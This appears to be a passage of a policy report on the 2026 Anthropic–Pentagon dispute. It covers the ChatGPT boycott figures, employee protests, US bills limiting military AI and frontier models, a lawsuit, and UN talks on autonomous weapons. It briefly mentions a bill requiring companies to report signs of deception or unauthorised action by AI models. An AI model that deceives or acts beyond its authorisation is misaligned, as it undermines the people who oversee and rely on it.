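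Comparing one day with the day before can also be misleading, so the average over several days is more useful. From 28 February to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times the level of the previous 30 days, an increase of 200%. With the same invented baseline of 1 uninstall per 1,000 users a day, ChatGPT would have lost 12 users in 1,000 over those four days instead of 4, which is an extra 0.8% of its users.

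Lee contrasted the 295% with a normal "uninstall rate" of 9%. That rate is the average daily change in uninstalls, not the share of users who leave, and it is a poor guide to the trend. If uninstalls grew 9% a day, they would multiply thirteenfold in a month. Averaging daily percentage changes overstates growth. For example, if uninstalls rise 50% and then fall by a third, they return to where they started, but the two changes average about +8%.

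Other measures moved much less. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% on the Saturday, but people probably use chatbots less at weekends, and the number was down only 2% from the previous week. Downloads rose 14% on Friday, then fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, which left them about 6% below Thursday's level. Daily users worldwide rose 3% on Monday. Website visits fell more, by 17% from the previous week.

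Users were more willing to complain than to leave. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775% on the Saturday, and it received more than 5,000 of them on 2 March. A Reddit post telling people to cancel and delete ChatGPT got 30,000 upvotes, according to Axios.

Some of the backlash had causes other than the contract. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on the same Saturday, and one person Common Dreams quoted was leaving because he thought AI companies were supporting "wars of aggression". Outlook Business' *'Cancel ChatGPT' Movement* listed surveillance, political donations and OpenAI's alleged links to the immigration agency ICE among users' reasons. Others were angry at Altman personally. The consultant Mark Gadala-Maria complained that Altman had said on television that he stood by Anthropic, then a few hours later took the contract Anthropic had lost. The hypocrisy research suggests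 that people would punish this kind of inconsistency.

Claude reached first place among free apps in the US App Store on 28 February, up from 124th a month earlier. According to AgentWiki's *Claude App Store Surge*, it was sixth on 25 February and fourth on the 26th, the day before OpenAI signed its agreement. Claude had therefore climbed 120 of the 123 places before the agreement, though the last three were the hardest because they meant passing some of the most popular apps in the country. Anthropic's public argument with the Pentagon may have helped earlier that week, but so may Claude's new features, including one that let people import memory from another chatbot.

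Claude's US downloads rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, so they doubled in two days. Claude was still a small app, and Lee estimated that ChatGPT had 60 times as many mobile users.

### Whether users came back

Users kept leaving for more than a weekend. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reported that weekly uninstalls in the US peaked between 9 and 15 March, at about 200% above average. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT then regained the lead and still held it in June, though by a much smaller margin than before.

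TechYes reported Sensor Tower figures showing that ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier, and 132% higher in April. But ChatGPT also had 78% more monthly users by April than a year earlier. If the figures cover the same countries, uninstalls per user were 1.3 times the previous year's level in April (2.32 ÷ 1.78), and between 1.9 and 2.9 times in March, depending on how many users ChatGPT had gained by then. Most of the increase in uninstalls per user had therefore disappeared within two months.

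ChatGPT's market share fell from over 50% in January to 46.4% by the end of May, when Gemini had 27.7% and Claude 10.3% (Mehta, 2026, *ChatGPT’s market share slips below 50% for first time*). Mehta suggests that the Pentagon deal sped up switching. But ChatGPT's web traffic had already fallen 5.6% in December 2025, while Gemini's rose 28.4% (Fortune, 2026). Gemini gained many of its users through Android phones and other Google products, and Google had its own Pentagon contract.

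Claude's share of the US market rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May, which is a more convincing sign of a lasting effect. Some of the people who tried Claude in March presumably stayed. But people also liked Claude for work, and Anthropic was spending over ten times as much on US advertising as a year earlier, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from its refusal.

OpenAI kept growing despite the backlash. It announced a billion active users around the start of August, and The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) noted that this was later than planned, which US media blamed on competition. By December it had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, up from 900 million and 50 million in February. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*,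 noted that the February subscriber count left out business plans. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* put paying business users at 9 million that month. Including them brings the February total to 59 million, so subscriptions grew by about 70% in nine months instead of doubling.

Sacra estimates that OpenAI's revenue also rose, from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second. The boycott may have slowed that growth, but it did not stop it.

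### Employees from Project Maven to the 2026 letters

Employees have been more successful than customers at changing what companies do, mostly because of one case. In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) recounts how thousands of staff signed a petition and several resigned before the company decided not to renew the contract. Press reports at the time put the numbers at about 4,000 signatures and a dozen resignations. The Pentagon got Maven from Palantir instead.

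In 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". It asked the leaders of the two competing companies to "stand together" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The Decoder initially counted nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 on 27 February, the day OpenAI signed its agreement. Engadget later counted over 450 in *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, almost 400 of them from Google. By the time TechRadar published *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the total was close to a thousand.

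More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two limits on Gemini. HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* described similar letters from workers at Amazon and Microsoft asking their employers to limit or reject such contracts. Both companies later accepted "all lawful uses" terms, according to Nolan.

Few people resigned. The most senior to leave over the agreement was Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported her departure and a court brief in which employees of rival companies, signing in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic. The brief was unusual because its signers asked a judge to act, while those who signed the letters had asked executives.

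Microsoft employees had protested with more success the year before. In September 2025 the company cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after journalists reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Employees had been protesting for months, and Microsoft had fired several of them. They could point to evidence that a customer had broken Microsoft's terms, which staff who object to work on a classified American network are unlikely to have.

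Some people in the industry agreed with the Pentagon that companies shouldn't have a veto. Altman criticised companies that abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, and Fortune read his remark as a veiled reply to Amodei. Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the US military.

The March polls show that some ordinary users and employees held this view, but they barely appear in the behavioural data. Someone who thought a supplier shouldn't overrule an elected government had no reason to delete ChatGPT, and an engineer who approves of a contract doesn't usually write an open letter about it.

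### Why OpenAI amended its agreement

On 28 February Altman defended the agreement and praised the Pentagon's respect for safety. By 2 March OpenAI had announced the new surveillance terms, and Altman apologised publicly for how the company had made the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic". He did not apologise for working with the military. QuitGPT's organisers say he also told an all-staff meeting that he had handled the deal badly.

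Research on boycotts makes it plausible that the pressure worked. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), the sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005. He found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of press coverage and when their reputation or sales had already fallen. King has argued that the threat to a company's reputation matters more than lost sales.

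OpenAI fitted that description well, because its market share was falling and news outlets around the world were covering the story. If King is right, the small number of cancellations is only weak evidence that the boycott failed. An inflated total could even work as well as an accurate one if enough outlets repeat it.

Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian who supports the campaign, argued in The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT* (2026) that the great boycotts succeeded because switching brands was easy. That ease helps explain why so many people joined, but it can also weaken a boycott. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and PitchBook estimated that OpenAI spends about $2.9 billion serving 910 million of them, or roughly $3 each. When a free user deletes the app, OpenAI loses a potential subscriber but also saves a little money.

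There are other explanations for the amendment. OpenAI had signed in a hurry, and its lawyers might have wanted to change the original text anyway because it didn't mention data bought from brokers. The Pentagon also had reasons to be flexible, because it had just banned one major supplier and was fighting a war. It was still exchanging drafts on surveillance with Anthropic on 4 March, so it may have had suitable wording ready. The Pentagon's situation would explain why it agreed to a change, but not why OpenAI asked for one so soon after Altman had defended the deal.

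Employees may have mattered more than users. OpenAI had spent months considering how its staff would react to ChatGPT's use on GenAI.mil, well before users threatened to cancel their subscriptions over its work with the Pentagon. It can also replace a $20 subscriber more easily than a senior researcher. But only around 50 of the letter's first 450 signatures came from OpenAI, and the best-known resignation became public after the amendment, so the argument that staff pressure mattered depends as much on what executives feared as on what employees did.

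Public criticism probably made OpenAI reopen the agreement within three days, and the Pentagon's need for a supplier probably made the change possible. There isn't enough evidence to separate the effect of users from that of employees or the press. The critics got only part of what they wanted, because they had objected to autonomous weapons as well as surveillance, and OpenAI left the weapons clause unchanged. Uninstalls peaked a week or more after the amendment, so it didn't satisfy the users who were leaving.

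### Less anger at Google, and in September

If people reacted mainly to contract terms, Google should have faced more backlash than OpenAI this spring. In late April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The agreement states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said that Google must also remove technical safeguards if they block a lawful use. He found no equivalent of OpenAI's surveillance guarantee in Google's agreement.

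About 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal, and the total later reached about a thousand. Far more had protested in 2018, when Google's workforce was roughly half the size. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement and called it "shameful", but Google didn't back down. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, was disappointed that a contract he considered "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's had caused less debate.

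Google was better prepared for employee protests than it had been in 2018. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, said the company had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Layoffs had also made staff more cautious. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues didn't know about the contract because Google never clearly announced it. Several competitors had already accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that it was only doing what everyone else did.

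Google was also a less likely target for public anger. Altman had expressed support for Anthropic's limits and then signed within hours of its punishment, which was easy to explain and to be angry about. Google signed two months later. Gemini is harder to boycott because it comes with many Android phones, while users can delete ChatGPT in seconds.

The September disclosures about OpenAI seem to have had even less effect on users, although the Pentagon's request for models with "minimal refusal rates" was arguably more alarming than anything in the February extracts. Big Technology's *OpenAI* (2026) reported in early November that ChatGPT had gained 200 million weekly users in two months, to reach 1.2 billion. A boycott of several hundred thousand people might not be visible in a figure that large, and Sensor Tower's uninstall data cover only the spring. But a reaction on the scale of March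 would have had to happen during one of ChatGPT's fastest periods of growth.

The quieter response fits Downs's attention cycle, but it also has simpler explanations. It wasn't clear that OpenAI had accepted the phrase, or that anyone had broken a promise. The records also described a contract from months earlier, so users had no new decision to try to reverse. Many of the people most likely to delete ChatGPT over military work had already done so in March.

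## What American legislators and litigants proposed

Members of Congress responded to the blacklisting of Anthropic by proposing limits on military AI. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, was drafting his within two weeks, and in June the Senate Armed Services Committee put its own rules into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act. Those rules had not become law as of 8 December 2026, and their central requirement repeated the Pentagon's existing policy, which permits autonomous weapons after a review.

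### Six proposals on military AI

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March, 18 days after the blacklisting. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Slotkin's office lists three uses of AI by the Pentagon that the bill would prohibit: lethal strikes by autonomous weapons, domestic mass surveillance, and launching nuclear weapons. The first two match the limits Anthropic had refused to drop.

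The bill's wording is weaker than that list. Responsible Statecraft reported that it would bar autonomous weapons from killing only when they did so "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", and that it would allow spying on people in the United States if there was a legal reason. Anthropic's terms had no such exception for autonomous warfare.

Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported on 11 March that Schiff was writing a bill too, but he didn't introduce it until June. By then several other Democrats had their own bills. A bipartisan pair in the House followed in July, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

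| Sponsor | Introduced | Main rule on weapons | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | 17 March | No lethal autonomous force without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" | Referred to the Senate Armed Services Committee |
| Kirsten Gillibrand (Democrat, New York) | 2 June | The Pentagon may not develop, buy or use autonomous weapons, with exceptions | Referred to the same committee |
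| Mark Kelly (Democrat, Arizona) | 4 June | Requirements for human judgment when autonomous weapons use force | The committee put substantial parts into its NDAA |
| Schiff | 8 June | A commander must keep ultimate control over the use of force | Referred to the same committee |
| Chris Coons and Jack Reed (Democrats, Delaware and Rhode Island) | 8 June | Human judgment and "ultimate human responsibility" | The committee based most of its NDAA rules on it |
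| Don Beyer (Democrat, Virginia) and Tom Barrett (Republican, Michigan) | July | Human oversight of AI weapons becomes federal law | Introduced in the House |

Neither Gillibrand's bill nor Schiff's sets a penalty for breaking its rules, so Congress would have to rely on hearings, reports and its control of the budget to enforce them. A ban on funding the weapons would probably be stronger, because officials who knowingly spend money that Congress hasn't made available can face prosecution under the Antideficiency Act.

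### The strictest bill and its exceptions

Gillibrand's Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, comes closest to a real ban. Under the bill, the Pentagon could not "develop, procure, field, or employ" an autonomous weapon, a term that would include weapons that a person supervises and can stop.

The bill exempts supervised weapons that defend a base, or a ship or vehicle with people on board, against an attack too fast or too large for humans to handle. These weapons could fire only at military objects, never at people. The Pentagon could also ask Congress to allow another autonomous weapon. It would have to explain why a weapon with a human in the loop couldn't do the job, and Congress would have to pass a resolution naming the weapon and its mission. Permission would expire after three years. The bill limits Senate debate to ten hours, so opponents couldn't filibuster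 and a simple majority would be enough. A party that controlled Congress and the White House could therefore exempt weapons from the ban one at a time.

The bill has two drafting mistakes. Before anyone could develop an excepted weapon, the secretary would have to certify that it had completed realistic testing, but nobody can test a weapon that doesn't exist yet. The certification rule also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which the bill defines to include ordinary homing missiles. Read literally, it would require Hegseth to certify a missile that a pilot fires at an aircraft the pilot has chosen. Committee lawyers could fix both fairly easily.

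Gillibrand's limits on surveillance are more detailed than the weapons clause in most of the other bills. The Pentagon could not use AI to track Americans inside the country, map their associations, give them risk scores or keep dossiers on them. It could use AI against specific threats to its staff and bases, for cybersecurity, or with a person's consent. A separate clause on data that anyone can buy applies only if the Pentagon's "primary purpose" is to get around legal protections. That purpose would be about as hard to prove as the intention that OpenAI's amended contract depends on.

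The bill would let the Pentagon keep using Maven. An official of at least under secretary rank would have to approve in writing any AI that helps choose targets. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, holds that rank. The Pentagon would also have to notify Congress 15 days before first using such AI, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. González, a critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft, called it "misleading" to suggest that the bill would prohibit military use of AI. That criticism is fair for targeting software but less so for autonomous weapons, which the bill would restrict.

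Gillibrand also included rules that would require AI companies to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours if someone stole a model, and within seven days if they found significant new signs of deception or unauthorised action by a model. These rules address fears about the models themselves, which were not part of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

Gillibrand had no cosponsors when she announced the bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). Her office planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the NDAA.

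### Schiff's bill

Schiff's bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, would restrict autonomous weapons without banning them. It would make a named commander accountable for each use of an AI-assisted weapon. That commander "shall exercise ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". For most autonomous weapons, three senior officials would also have to approve the design before development and the finished weapon before the military used it.

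Under one of the proposal's strictest rules, a drone that lost contact with its operator could keep attacking a target a person had already chosen, but could not choose new ones. This would rule out drones that select new targets after the enemy jams their radios, an ability that is a major military reason to build them.

The bill would ban tracking people in the United States with AI and purchased location data unless a court had issued an order for that person or the law otherwise required it. It would also ban using AI to infer someone's religion, immigration status or politics. Other agencies that received the Pentagon's data would have to follow the same rules, which would make the rules harder to evade by sharing data.

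However, a later section of Schiff's bill exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from all of these prohibitions. A program that searches location records isn't a weapon, so a government lawyer could argue that the surveillance ban doesn't apply to it. Schiff presumably didn't intend this, because the bill applies the ban to intelligence analysis.

The rules for existing weapons have a similar problem. If the secretary can't confirm that a weapon complies, the Pentagon must "immediately cease all use" of it. But the secretary must also send Congress a plan for fixing the weapon, including any national security justification for its "continued use". A twice-yearly report would then have to include the reasons the Pentagon was still fielding weapons that didn't comply. In practice, the Pentagon could keep using a weapon and explain why to Congress.

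### How a ban turned into a duty to review

In June, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged the armed services committees to reserve the decision to kill for humans and not to let operators "rubber-stamp" a machine's recommendations. Gillibrand proposed a similar restriction as a ban with exceptions, while Slotkin's proposal permitted autonomous force with enough human judgment. The Senate committee adopted a provision closer to Slotkin's.

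Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quoted the committee's ban on lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase is undefined and almost the same as one in Directive 3000.09, so an officer might satisfy it by sending a drone into an area and letting it choose its own targets. The committee would also write the directive's review process into law, so its proposal would mostly require reviews of machines that might decide to kill, instead of prohibiting them as had been demanded.

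The committee did add some useful safeguards. The Arms Control Association reported that weapons would have to allow human supervision, have a way to be stopped and record how they chose targets. A drone designed to hunt beyond radio contact might fail the supervision requirement if the Pentagon took it literally. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses. But the rules give much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

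Even a law that copied the directive word for word would have some value, because a defence secretary can rewrite a directive but not a statute. On 5 June Trump told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update the directive. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly's provision would in effect override that order by preventing the Pentagon from removing humans from the kill chain.

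The committee was stricter about nuclear weapons. Its text prohibits using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It omits the ban in Gillibrand's bill on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

Its protection against domestic surveillance is weaker. Bloomberg Law described a ban on using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, but the Arms Control Association found the text less specific than the other Democratic senators' bills. This is a bit surprising, since early polls found that people in both parties opposed forcing AI companies to help analyse citizens' data. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, argued that important gaps also remained in civilian protection.

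The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, the draft would also permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. Senators who accepted the safeguards were therefore not necessarily trying to slow the Pentagon's adoption of these technologies.

In the FY2026 NDAA, Congress prohibited the Pentagon from using or buying AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from certain foreign countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The ban is based on where a system comes from, so it doesn't restrict what the Pentagon does with an American model. The same law included a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons, which LawAI's *AI Governance in the FY26 NDAA* lists as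 a notable provision.

### The House version and the December texts

The House asked for less in its bill, which would have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that recommends targets or influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would cover Maven more directly than a rule on autonomous weapons would, but the Pentagon would decide what they required. The House Armed Services Committee placed this provision right after a section on deploying AI models quickly. Field (2026) found in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the House bill was generally friendlier to industry and the Senate bill was at times more rigid.

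The full House passed its bill, but the Senate did not get the 60 votes it needed to move towards debate. The vote on 14 July was 50 to 46, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) still compared a bill the House had passed with one that only a Senate committee had approved. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) called for "robust guardrails" in the final law.

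Both chambers released new versions of the defence bill on 8 December, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that they had not settled all their differences. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. The House Armed Services Committee's one-page summary, *FY27 NDAA*, lists autonomous systems among the technologies the bill would accelerate. It doesn't mention limits on military AI, but at one page it leaves out most of the bill.

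### What states can do

State legislatures can't tell the US military which weapons to use, because the Constitution puts federal law above state law. They can restrict their own police, and two state laws address issues similar to those in the military bills.

In 2015 North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones. The original bill would have banned all weapons, but legislators narrowed it, so the police could still use weapons such as tear gas. Montana's Senate Bill 282, from 2025, stops state and local authorities from getting around warrant requirements by buying sensitive personal data, such as location records. Both laws are older than the Anthropic dispute, so it can't have caused them. Montana's law shows that legislators can restrict government purchases of data without mentioning AI.

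### Whether the dispute caused the federal bills

The best evidence of a connection between the standoff and the bills comes from Schiff. He began drafting during the standoff, and Gizmodo quoted him as saying, "I wish we had more voices like Anthropic out there". When he introduced the HALO Act, he said "the past few months" had shown an urgent need for guardrails, according to Developments Today's *New Legislation Targets Autonomous Weapons*. The timing and subjects of Sen. Elissa Slotkin's bill also suggest a connection, but in a statement published by her office, she justified it by the need for human responsibility in war, Americans' rights and the AI race with China.

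Gillibrand's and Schiff's bills would limit what the Pentagon may do with AI, whoever supplied it. Neither bill names Anthropic or would stop the Pentagon from blacklisting the next company that refused its terms, which suggests that protecting Anthropic was not the main purpose of either.

The NDAA's schedule explains some of the activity. Gillibrand, Kelly, Schiff, Coons and Reed introduced their bills between 2 and 8 June, and the committee finished its draft of the NDAA on 10 June. Senators who want something in the NDAA tend to publish proposals just before the committee meets, whatever is in the news. Trump also issued his order on the directive that week. It came too late to have prompted Gillibrand's or Kelly's bill, though it could have influenced the committee.

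Some of the ideas were also older. Senator Ed Markey and three House members, two Democrats and a Republican, had proposed the ban on AI nuclear launches in 2023. The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2024, but it never became law. The definition of autonomous weapons came from the Pentagon. These examples fit Kingdon's theory, described earlier, that legislators act quickly when they already have a solution.

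The war with Iran is another plausible cause. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told O'Shaughnessy and Oyer that Congress was responding to fears among the public and allies that autonomous systems could kill civilians without a clear human decision-maker. In April a coalition of faith leaders asked Congress for meaningful human control over AI weapons, possibly in reaction to the war, the dispute or both.

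Journalists linked the bills to Anthropic more readily than the evidence supports. MeriTalk reasonably presented the court cases as background, but Bloomberg Law said in a headline that fears about Anthropic had led to the proposed ban. The dispute probably explains why Schiff and Slotkin acted in March and why they put autonomous weapons and surveillance in the same bill. It explains much less about the committee's final wording, most of which came from another bill and an older Pentagon policy.

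A legislative record is good evidence of what someone proposed and when, but weaker evidence of why. A senator might mention Anthropic to get press coverage for a bill they had long wanted, or omit the company because they needed Republican votes and the president had attacked it. Earlier drafts and messages between staff would be better evidence of motive than press statements.

The committee approved the whole NDAA by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it, even though it contained his provision on human control, because he objected to the bill's $1.15 trillion cost and to Trump's conduct of the war. The vote is therefore not a reliable count of support for or opposition to human control.

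In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, Slotkin said she expected her proposal to be in the committee's base text, the draft that members start from, and took this as a sign that both parties agreed on it. Republicans did accept rules on human judgment into that text, though mostly from Coons and Reed's bill. This suggests that the idea had support beyond Anthropic's Democratic defenders, but it may also mean that the rules were too mild for anyone to object to.

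### Wider bans on advanced AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories ranged from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser.

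The statement appeared four months before Anthropic's refusal, so the refusal can't have caused it. Its concerns include national security, along with lost jobs, lost freedoms and human extinction. But the ban it proposes would apply even to a civilian laboratory that had never sold anything to the Pentagon. The statement has no legal force and doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

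Three proposals in Congress would partly establish such control. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by 4 December.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Distinctive rule | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
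| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) | The government could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Approval applies to release, so a company could still build a model for its own use |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

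The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. None of the three proposals strictly bans a class of AI, because companies could develop advanced models if they satisfied the regulator. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to restricting development. The proposals mainly address the danger of the models themselves, which would exist even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms. Schiff sponsored both the MONITOR Act and the HALO Act, which shows that the same politician can have both concerns, but not that one concern led to the other.

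On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking a court order to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

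The nonprofits will probably struggle. California's unfair competition law lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property, and a future danger to everyone isn't an obvious financial loss to a campaign group. Company leaders' warnings are evidence that they knew of a risk, but the nonprofits would still have to show that developing the models was an unfair practice. Even if they won, the order would bind five companies and leave their competitors free to continue. Anthropic is also a defendant, so the suit doesn't really continue the campaign in its favour.

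### The arguments over limits on the Pentagon

The military case against a ban is strongest when humans are too slow or can't communicate with the weapon. A ship may have seconds to respond to dozens of incoming missiles, and a drone may lose its radio link just as it reaches the battlefield. Gillibrand's exceptions cover the ship's defenses if people are on board. They don't cover a supervised weapon that protects an uncrewed ship, because there is nobody on board to defend, so the Pentagon would have to ask Congress for permission. Schiff's bill would let such weapons skip advance review.

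Supporters answer that the rules leave most military AI alone. Americans for Responsible Innovation told the committees that requiring a human decision to kill "would not prevent the military from leveraging and using AI". That is true of intelligence, logistics and weapons that wait for approval. But a commander who has lost contact with drones can't approve their strikes, so a strict rule would sometimes make the military give up an effective weapon. The case for accepting that loss depends on how often such weapons would attack the wrong people, and there is little public evidence about this.

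Competition with China makes any restriction harder to defend. Congress can stop the Pentagon from buying DeepSeek's models but not the Chinese army from building autonomous weapons, so a ban on American development could leave the United States without a weapon its opponents have. Slotkin tried to answer this concern by presenting limits as compatible with winning the AI race. The argument has some merit, because a rule about who approves a strike doesn't prevent research into better sensors or software. It is less convincing for Gillibrand's bill, which restricts development as well as use.

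But some reasons for a limit don't depend on what China does. If an American system misidentifies a school, it could kill the people inside whether or not China has the same system. Foreign competition matters even less to the ban on domestic surveillance, since China being better at monitoring its own citizens gives the Pentagon no reason to monitor Americans.

The Pentagon also argues that it already follows such limits. In late February, during the standoff with Anthropic, its spokesman Sean Parnell said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. A report on Slotkin's bill, carried by Newswav, quoted his statement. If the Pentagon does follow these limits, a law would merely repeat existing rules while adding paperwork and the risk that a badly drafted clause would block something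 useful.

Slotkin told an Armed Services Committee hearing that there was "really no law" to guide the military's use of AI. She overstated this, since the Constitution, surveillance statutes and the law of war all apply to AI. But the only American rule specifically about human judgment in autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, and Trump has ordered its revision. Parnell's statement also makes the Pentagon's objection less convincing, because if it doesn't want these weapons, a ban would barely restrict it. The Pentagon would have a better case against particular definitions than against any ban at all.

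The bills' definitions of autonomous weapons cause problems. Under Gillibrand's bill, a weapon is autonomous if it can "select and engage" targets by itself. Schiff's bill uses "identify, select, *or* engage", so a weapon could qualify just by recognising a tank, even if a person then decided whether to fire. His bill therefore exempts systems whose only purpose is to identify targets. It also exempts mines, which explode without a person choosing the victim and arguably fit the definition better than most drones do.

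The committee's alternative is vaguer than the ban, though opponents can fairly say that legislators shouldn't ban weapons they can't describe. A lawyer can work out whether a weapon fires without an operator's approval, but "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves the Pentagon to decide how much judgment is appropriate.

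## What governments did in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats in Geneva were also debating how much human judgment a weapon needs, in almost the same words as US senators. A majority of governments there wanted to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons in 2026, but a single government can block a decision. In November the governments settled for two more years of drafting, without deciding whether the result would be binding.

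### How the talks work

The 128 parties to the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The convention restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as one banning blinding lasers, and supporters of a treaty want to add a protocol on autonomous weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a proposal. Stop Killer Robots complained in *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018) that this lets one state or a small group thwart the majority.

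A Group of Governmental Experts, made up of national delegations, does most of the drafting. In 2023 the parties asked the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument", leaving open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft known as the "rolling text" and revised it after countries proposed changes. The group held 30 days of formal meetings on this over three years.

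A veto can weaken a text even if nobody uses it. Suppose 127 countries want a rule that weapons must behave predictably, and one doesn't. The 127 can insist on the rule and get no agreement, or accept a weaker agreement without it. The country that cares least about reaching an agreement therefore has the most bargaining power, especially on the last night of the talks.

Supporters of a treaty generally want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reported that the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both want the ban to cover unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people. Under that ban, a drone that finds and attacks soldiers by itself would be illegal, however accurate it was. The Harpy, which attacks radar, could remain legal if it behaved predictably and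 its users obeyed limits on where and how long it operated.

The expert group discussed a narrower prohibition, on weapons that can't comply with international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war. That law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so such a ban would mostly restate it. Two governments could therefore both support "prohibitions and regulations" and still disagree about whether to ban anything new. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) objected that the group had not dealt at all with weapons that target people.

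### March: an argument about "human control"

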